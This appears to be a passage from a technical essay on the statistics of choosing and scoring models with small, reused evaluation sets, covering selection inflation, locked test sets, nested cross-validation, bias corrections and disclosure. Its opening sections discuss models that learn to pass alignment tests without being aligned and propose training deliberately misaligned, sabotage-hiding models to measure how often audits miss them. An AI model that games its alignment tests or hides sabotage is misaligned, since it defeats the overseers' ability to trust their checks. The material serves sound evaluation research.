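In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers used Petri to score each attempt. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was the validation set this time, so the 65% may be inflated because it was selected for being the highest score.

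### Reserve some tests, or select on none?

Under one proposed policy, the developer trains on almost none of the alignment tests, uses some to choose among training recipes, and reserves the best for a final judgement. A stricter alternative is to choose recipes on other grounds and use alignment tests only to decide whether to release the model.

If recipes are random draws from a list, the stricter policy has no advantage. Suppose the developer has two tests, each as accurate as the one in the earlier example, with independent errors. A model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned, whether the developer used the first test to choose it or ran both at the end. But only 9% of untested models would pass both, so a developer who makes a single attempt would usually have nothing to release. The stricter policy makes sense if revised models learn to pass the tests without becoming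 aligned, because then each round of selection makes the tests less informative.

Reserving a test is most useful if it can catch misaligned models that the tests used for selection miss. If it misses the same ones, it adds almost nothing. The developer also needs to decide in advance what to do if the model fails the final test. Revising the model and running the test again would turn it into another validation set, but ignoring the failure would make the test pointless.

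To compare the policies, researchers first need to know how often a test misses misaligned models before any selection. They can estimate this by deliberately training models to misbehave. In January 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether its audits catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly. Models that hide their sabotage would be a harder test and are closer to the case that worries critics.

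The next step would be to give three groups of developers many recipes, some of which deliberately produce misaligned models. One group would discard failures and draw again, another would revise the recipes after each failure, and the third would train against the test. If about half of the second group's passing models were aligned, which is the share Bayes' rule gives for random draws, selection would be doing little damage. If the share fell toward 10%, the case against selecting on alignment tests would be much stronger.

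About eight passing models from independent recipes would be enough for an 80% chance of distinguishing 50% from 10% at the 5% level (one-sided). In the first group, where 18% of models pass, getting eight would mean training about 44. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more. The researchers would also have to repeat the comparison after different numbers of revisions, since a test might still work after two rounds but not after twenty. Deliberately misaligned models may be easier or harder to catch than models that become misaligned by accident, so the results might not apply to ordinary training.

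## How should a small and costly evaluation set be used?

Suppose a developer has 400 test cases that are too expensive to replace, such as requests about pathogens where an expert has to judge every reply. The developer wants to choose among 20 candidates and publish the winner's score. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all 20 have a true score of 80%.

On 400 examples, each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2.0 points. If the developer uses all 400 both to choose a candidate and to report its score, and the candidates' errors are independent, the expected inflation is 1.87 × 2.0, or about 3.7 points. Real candidates share many errors, which reduces the inflation. With a correlation of 0.75, meaning here that two candidates disagree on 8% of the examples, it falls by half, to about 1.9 points.

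The developer could instead choose the winner using 200 examples and report its score on the other 200. They could also repeat this with the halves swapped and average the two scores. The table compares these options. The typical error is the root mean square difference between the published score and 80%.

| Use of the 400 examples | Average published score (independent errors) | Typical error, independent | Typical error, correlation 0.75 | Candidate replies to judge |
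|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and report on all 400 | 83.7% | 3.9 points | 2.6 points | 8,000 |
| Choose on 200, report on 200 | 80.0% | 2.8 points | 2.8 points | 4,200 |
| Split, swap the halves and average | 80.0% | 2.2 points | 2.0 points | 8,000 |

When candidates share most of their errors, the biased score is typically slightly closer to the truth than the score from a single split. But it is too high about 85% of the time, and averaging many biased scores wouldn't remove the bias. Swapping the halves and averaging the two scores is more accurate than either method, but the two halves may pick different winners. The average then measures how well the developer's selection method works, rather than how well one model performs.

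If the candidates' true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points and their errors were independent, using only 200 examples to choose the winner would also lower its expected true score from 82.6% to 82.2%.

### Examples that the developer opens once

The simplest remedy is a locked test set. The developer randomly sets aside 200 of the 400 examples before running any candidate on them, uses the other 200 to choose a winner, and scores only that winner on the locked examples. The method assumes that both halves come from the same source and that nobody has looked at the locked results. It works however the developer chose the winner, including by intuition or a long adaptive search. However, the margin of error is wide, here 5.5 points either way, and the developer can use the locked set only once.

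Select-then-confirm uses the second half for a decision instead of a measurement. Before opening it, the developer writes down one claim, such as "the winner is better than the model now in use", and the test that would confirm it. With 8% disagreement between the two models, the difference in their scores has a standard error of 2.0 points on 200 examples. The winner then needs a true advantage of about 5 points for an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the developer tests three finalists on the second half, each has to pass at a third of the 5% level, and the advantage needed rises to about 6 points. The developer has to make this allowance at the start, because trying the runner-up only after the winner fails also counts as a second attempt.

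Eliminating candidates in stages can save a lot of expert time. If all 20 candidates answer 100 examples, the best five answer another 100, and only the winner answers the last 200, the expert judges 2,700 replies, compared with 4,200 if all 20 had answered the first 200. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) applied the same idea to training in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*. They stopped training any configuration that was significantly worse on the first few folds, and reported that this typically made the search two to five times faster.

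### When the candidates still have to be trained

Sometimes the 400 examples are all the labeled data there is, and the 20 candidates are training settings rather than finished models. A locked half would then leave only 200 examples for training. Nested cross-validation avoids this by testing the whole process of choosing:

1. Divide the 400 examples into ten parts and set one aside.
2. On the other 360, cross-validate all 20 settings, pick the best, and train a model with it.
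3. Score that model on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the ten parts and average the scores.
5. Choose a setting again using all 400 examples, and train the model to release.

With ten inner folds, the developer trains about 2,200 models, compared with about 200 for ordinary cross-validation. Every choice also has to be made inside step 2, including any that a person makes after looking at the data. The early gene studies went wrong by making choices outside that step.

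Nobody has tested the released model, so the result of step 4 isn't its score. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, showed that ordinary cross-validation has this limitation even without tuning. For ordinary linear regression, they proved that it estimates the average error of models trained on many datasets of the same size better than it estimates the error of the one model the developer has. Once the inputs are fixed, the estimate is statistically independent of that model's true error, so cross-validating someone else's data with the same inputs would be just as informative about that error. A researcher comparing training methods may want the average, but a company about to release one model usually doesn't. The problem doesn't arise for finished checkpoints or prompts, because each candidate is itself scored on the 400 examples.

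Bates and colleagues also found that the usual error bars were too narrow. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They propose a method for computing wider intervals, which they also call nested cross-validation. It corrects the width of the interval but doesn't address the bias from tuning, so a developer who uses it may still need to account for selection.

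### A cheap correction that can go too far

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, proposed a way to estimate the bias without training more models. Let θ̂ be the setting with the lowest error over all K folds, and θ̂_k the one with the lowest error on fold k alone. If e_k is the error on fold k, the estimated bias is

(1/K) × Σ [e_k(θ̂) − e_k(θ̂_k)]

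The developer adds this to the winner's cross-validated error. The idea is that the best setting on one fold beats the overall winner there partly by luck, just as the overall winner beat the other settings on the whole set partly by luck.

In their example, a classifier used gene activity to separate tumors from healthy tissue. The best setting had a cross-validated error of 4.7%, which the correction raised to 7.4%. The error on separate test samples was 8%. Over 100 repetitions, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%.

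The correction can be too large when the folds are small. If the candidates are equally good, luck inflates the winner's score on the whole set by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and it inflates the best score on a single fold by √K times as much. Under a normal approximation, the estimated bias is therefore √K − 1 times the true bias, which is about right for four folds but 2.2 times the true bias for ten. With the 400 examples in ten folds and independent errors, the developer would subtract 7 or 8 points from a score that was only 3.7 points too high.

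Tibshirani and Tibshirani's own simulations include a case like this. With 40 examples and no signal, the true error of a nearest-neighbor classifier was 50% and its best cross-validated error was 43.0%. The correction raised that to 57.7% with ten folds and to 52.4% with five. The correction was accurate for most of the other classifiers, perhaps because their errors behave less like independent draws. It takes almost no extra computation, so it is useful as a warning that the bias may be large, but it is a weak basis for a published score.

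Tsamardinos and colleagues suggest resampling instead. The developer keeps every candidate's result on every example and draws 400 examples with replacement. They pick the best candidate on that sample and score it on the examples the draw left out (147 on average). They repeat this a few hundred times and average the scores. The average again estimates the performance of the selection procedure. The method needs no further training or expert judgments, and Tsamardinos and colleagues report that it estimates the bias about as well as nested cross-validation.

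### An interval for the winner's true score

A developer who has used all 400 examples to choose among 20 candidates can still report a valid confidence interval for the winner's score. The Bonferroni correction widens every candidate's interval so that, with 95% confidence, all 20 contain the true scores. The winner's interval is therefore valid whichever candidate wins. Here the correction increases the margin of error from 3.9 to 6.0 points.

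That is wasteful if some candidates had no realistic chance of winning. The zoom correction, which Zrnic and Fithian (2024) introduced in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, allocates most of the permitted error to the candidates that could plausibly have won. If the winner is far ahead of the others, its interval is almost as narrow as the ordinary one. The method works even when nobody knows how the candidates' errors are related. However, the list of candidates can't depend on the results, so the method doesn't cover prompts that the developer rewrote after seeing earlier scores.

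The zoom correction gives no advantage over Bonferroni in the 400-example case if the candidates are about equally good. It reduces the margin below the winner's score only if some candidate is more than four Bonferroni margins (24 points) behind. It reduces the margin above the score only if some candidate is more than 12 points behind. Twenty equally good candidates would typically span about 7 points, so neither margin would shrink. If 15 of them were far worse, the margin would fall to about 5.2 points.

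Zrnic and Fithian also used their method to list the models that could truly be the best. On Chatbot Arena data from 2024, at 90% confidence, their method listed six models by win rate, compared with nine using the Bonferroni correction. It listed one model by rating, compared with two using Bonferroni.

Correcting the winner's interval for selection can support a stronger safety claim than splitting the examples. The winner averages 83.7% on all 400 examples, and its corrected lower limit averages 77.7%. On an untouched half, it averages 80% with a margin of 5.5 points, so its lower limit averages 74.5%. Even when the correlation is 0.75 and the winner averages only 81.9% on all the examples, its corrected lower limit averages 75.9%. A developer who only needs to show that a model scores at least 75% may do better to use all the examples and correct for selection, but still needs the split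 to get an unbiased single figure.

### The performance of the whole tuning procedure

SIREN, the reporting method by Zhang and colleagues mentioned in connection with prompt search, asks how well a tuning procedure performs on average when a developer runs it and deploys the result. It starts after the search has ended, with a fixed shortlist and a separate pool of examples:

1. Split the pool in half at random.
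2. Score the shortlist on one half and turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for higher scores.
3. Calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half.
4. Repeat for ten random splits and average.

A bootstrap then gives an interval that includes the uncertainty in the weights. Zhang and colleagues use smooth weights because choosing a single winner is unstable near ties. In their simulations, the coverage of 95% intervals fell to 89.8% with a single winner but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with smooth weights.

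The tests of SIREN used math and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, with 11 open models, two tuning programs and four budgets. The table shows how far each method's estimate was, on average, from a reference value for the weighted rule.

| Questions and tuning program | Winner's score on the whole pool | Winner on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 points | +2.25 points | −0.01 points |
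| Math, DSPy | +1.43 points | +0.67 points | −0.05 points |
| Law, random search | +1.90 points | +1.17 points | +0.08 points |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 points | +0.08 points | −0.20 points |

The gap between the first two columns, 0.7 to 0.9 points, is a better guide to the inflation in these experiments than the gap between the first column and the reference. The second column averages ten splits, and no winner is scored on the examples used to choose it, yet its results are also above the reference. This is because the weighted rule, at its default setting, gives almost equal weights when accuracies are between 0 and 1. Among the 20 candidates here, one that scored 84% when the others averaged 80% would get a weight of 5.2% instead of 5%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and a real winner is often better than that.

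SIREN's small errors are also weak evidence about results on fresh questions, because Zhang and colleagues calculated the reference from 100,000 random splits of the same results. The close match mainly shows that ten splits are enough to approximate 100,000. A developer who will release the top scorer should use either a setting that puts most of the weight on the highest scorers or the repeated splits in the second column.

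### Whether to accept one change

A developer who improves a model step by step may only want to know whether the latest change helped. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes an acceptance test that works as a series of bets. The developer starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and runs the old and new versions on the same examples, ignoring those where both are right or both are wrong. On each remaining example, they bet half their money that the new version got it right. A win multiplies their money by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. They accept the change if their money ever reaches 20 units.

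If the change has no effect, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the result after every example and stop early, which would invalidate an ordinary test. Eight wins in a row are enough to accept the new version. If the two versions disagree on 32 of the 400 examples and the wins and losses are evenly mixed, the new version needs about 23 wins and 9 losses, a lead of 3.5 percentage points. An ordinary one-sided test on all 400 examples would require only 22 wins and 10 losses.

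ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models that rewrote their own prompts, using 40 examples to decide which changes to accept and 120 others to check them. Each run began with a harmful instruction in the prompt, so removing it was a real improvement. The keep-if-better rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of these showed no gain on the 120 checking examples. PACE accepted only the real improvement in every run and used about 18% fewer evaluations. In other runs, where there was no large improvement to find, keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 changes and PACE accepted fewer than one.

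An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of examples did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so the results are better evidence for testing each change than for using PACE in particular. The real improvement was also very large, between 57 and 74 points. When ZayxShawn reduced it to about 18 points, PACE captured 14 points on average and keep-if-better captured all 18. Strict acceptance rules may reject too many of the small improvements that are common in practice, as they did in Hu and Tang's whole-run comparisons.

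The 5% limit applies to each change separately, so a developer who tests 20 useless changes should expect up to one false acceptance. The proof doesn't cover changes that the developer designed using earlier results on the same examples. ZayxShawn leaves that case as an empirical question.

### Getting more from each example

Paired scoring is the cheapest way to get more precise comparisons from a small evaluation set. When two candidates disagree on 8% of examples, pairing makes the comparison between them as precise as an unpaired comparison with four times as many examples. However, it doesn't remove all the inflation from selecting the highest score, and it doesn't make each candidate's own score more precise.

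Automatic grading can help when expert judgment is the main expense. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, describe methods that grade many replies automatically and use a small number of human labels to correct the result. In the simplest version, the estimate is

average automatic score on all replies + average of (human score − automatic score) on the labeled ones

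If the labeled replies are a random sample, the second term removes the automatic grader's bias on average. Suppose the developer can add 4,000 cheap, unlabeled replies to the 400 that an expert has judged. If the grader disagrees with the expert on 4% of replies, the standard error falls from 2.0 to about 1.2 points, the same as if the expert had judged more than 1,100 replies. If they disagree on 10%, it falls only to 1.7, and above about 14% this version has a larger standard error than the expert's labels alone.

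The developer has to make this correction separately for each candidate, because the grader's bias may differ between them. With 20 candidates, that takes 20 sets of human labels. The corrected scores still contain sampling error, so picking the highest one produces a winner's curse.

Benchmark compression reduces the number of model runs by testing a model on a subset of the questions and estimating its result on the full benchmark. Some methods pick questions with varied content, some use earlier models' answers to find questions that represent many others, and some choose questions as the test proceeds. Ling and colleagues cite evidence that, for some popular benchmarks, less than 20% of the questions can give results close to those from the full set.

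Most of those benchmarks have over a thousand questions, so they can be cut more safely than a 400-example set. A random fifth of that set would be 80 examples, and its score would typically differ from the full-set score by about 4 points. Methods that use earlier models' answers could do better, but a new safety test may have no earlier results. According to Ling and colleagues, the advantage of these methods may also shrink when a new model is much more capable than the earlier ones, and random sampling can then remain competitive. A subset that preserves the overall ranking can still reverse the order of two models with close scores.

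Even a perfect compression method only reproduces the result on the original 400 examples, including the 3.7 points of inflation if the developer picks the best of 20. It can reduce selection bias only if the developer spends the savings on new examples.

### Who controls the examples

Makers of medical software face the same problem, because they may update a product many times but have few confirmed patient cases to test it on. Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues (2021), including researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, studied this in *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms*. They adapted Thresholdout to AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks patients with a disease above those without it. In their simulations, this substantially reduced overfitting to the reused cases but made the results less precise.

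An evaluator can get some of this protection more simply by limiting what they tell the company. Suppose they hold 400 patient cases and allow the company ten attempts to show that an update is better than the approved version. They answer only "pass" or "fail", and each attempt has to pass at the 0.5% significance level. If the two versions disagree on 32 cases, the update has to win at least 24 of them, which gives it a lead of 4 percentage points across all 400 cases. If the company had only one attempt, at the 5% level, a lead of 3 points would be enough.

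The total chance of approving a useless update is then at most 5%, even if the company designs each update after hearing that the last one failed. Until an update passes, the company hears only "fail", so it could have listed the same ten updates in advance. This argument fails if the evaluator also returns scores or reveals which cases the software got wrong. It also covers only the first pass, after which the evaluator needs a new allowance. The strict test can also keep better updates from patients, because an update has to be about 5 points better to have an 80% chance of passing.

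These rules depend on an accurate count of attempts, so the evaluator should keep a log of every version scored, with the date, who asked and what they learned. If a developer reports the best of three candidates but the log lists 20, the expected inflation in the reported score on 400 examples is 3.7 points instead of 1.7, assuming independent errors.

Replacing used examples limits how long any adaptation to them can last. An evaluator might retire 100 of the 400 examples after each release, add 100 new ones from the same source, and check whether the winner keeps its lead over the other candidates on the new examples. With a correlation of 0.75, the standard error of that lead on 100 examples is about 2 points, so one round would reveal only large inflation. The new examples may also be harder, so the evaluator should run some older models on both sets before comparing scores across releases.

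An outside evaluator can enforce all of this better than a developer who owns the test. But keeping the examples private doesn't by itself prevent selection bias, because a company that submits 20 candidates and publishes the best score gets the same inflation whoever holds the examples. The evaluator also needs to let someone independent inspect the questions and labels, since the developer can't see them to point out errors.

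### What to disclose

A report on a model chosen or tested with a small set should state:

- how many candidates the developer scored, including abandoned ones, and whether earlier results shaped later candidates
- how many examples there were, where they came from, and how many came from each source
- which examples guided the choice, and whether the published score comes from the same ones
- who could see the questions, labels, scores or individual failures, and how often anyone had used the set before
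- the rule for choosing or accepting a candidate, and whether the developer fixed it in advance
- the scores of the other candidates, and how often the winner and runner-up disagreed
- the interval, any correction for selection, and whether the result describes the released model or the procedure that produced it
- for automatic grading, how many replies people checked and how often they disagreed with the grader
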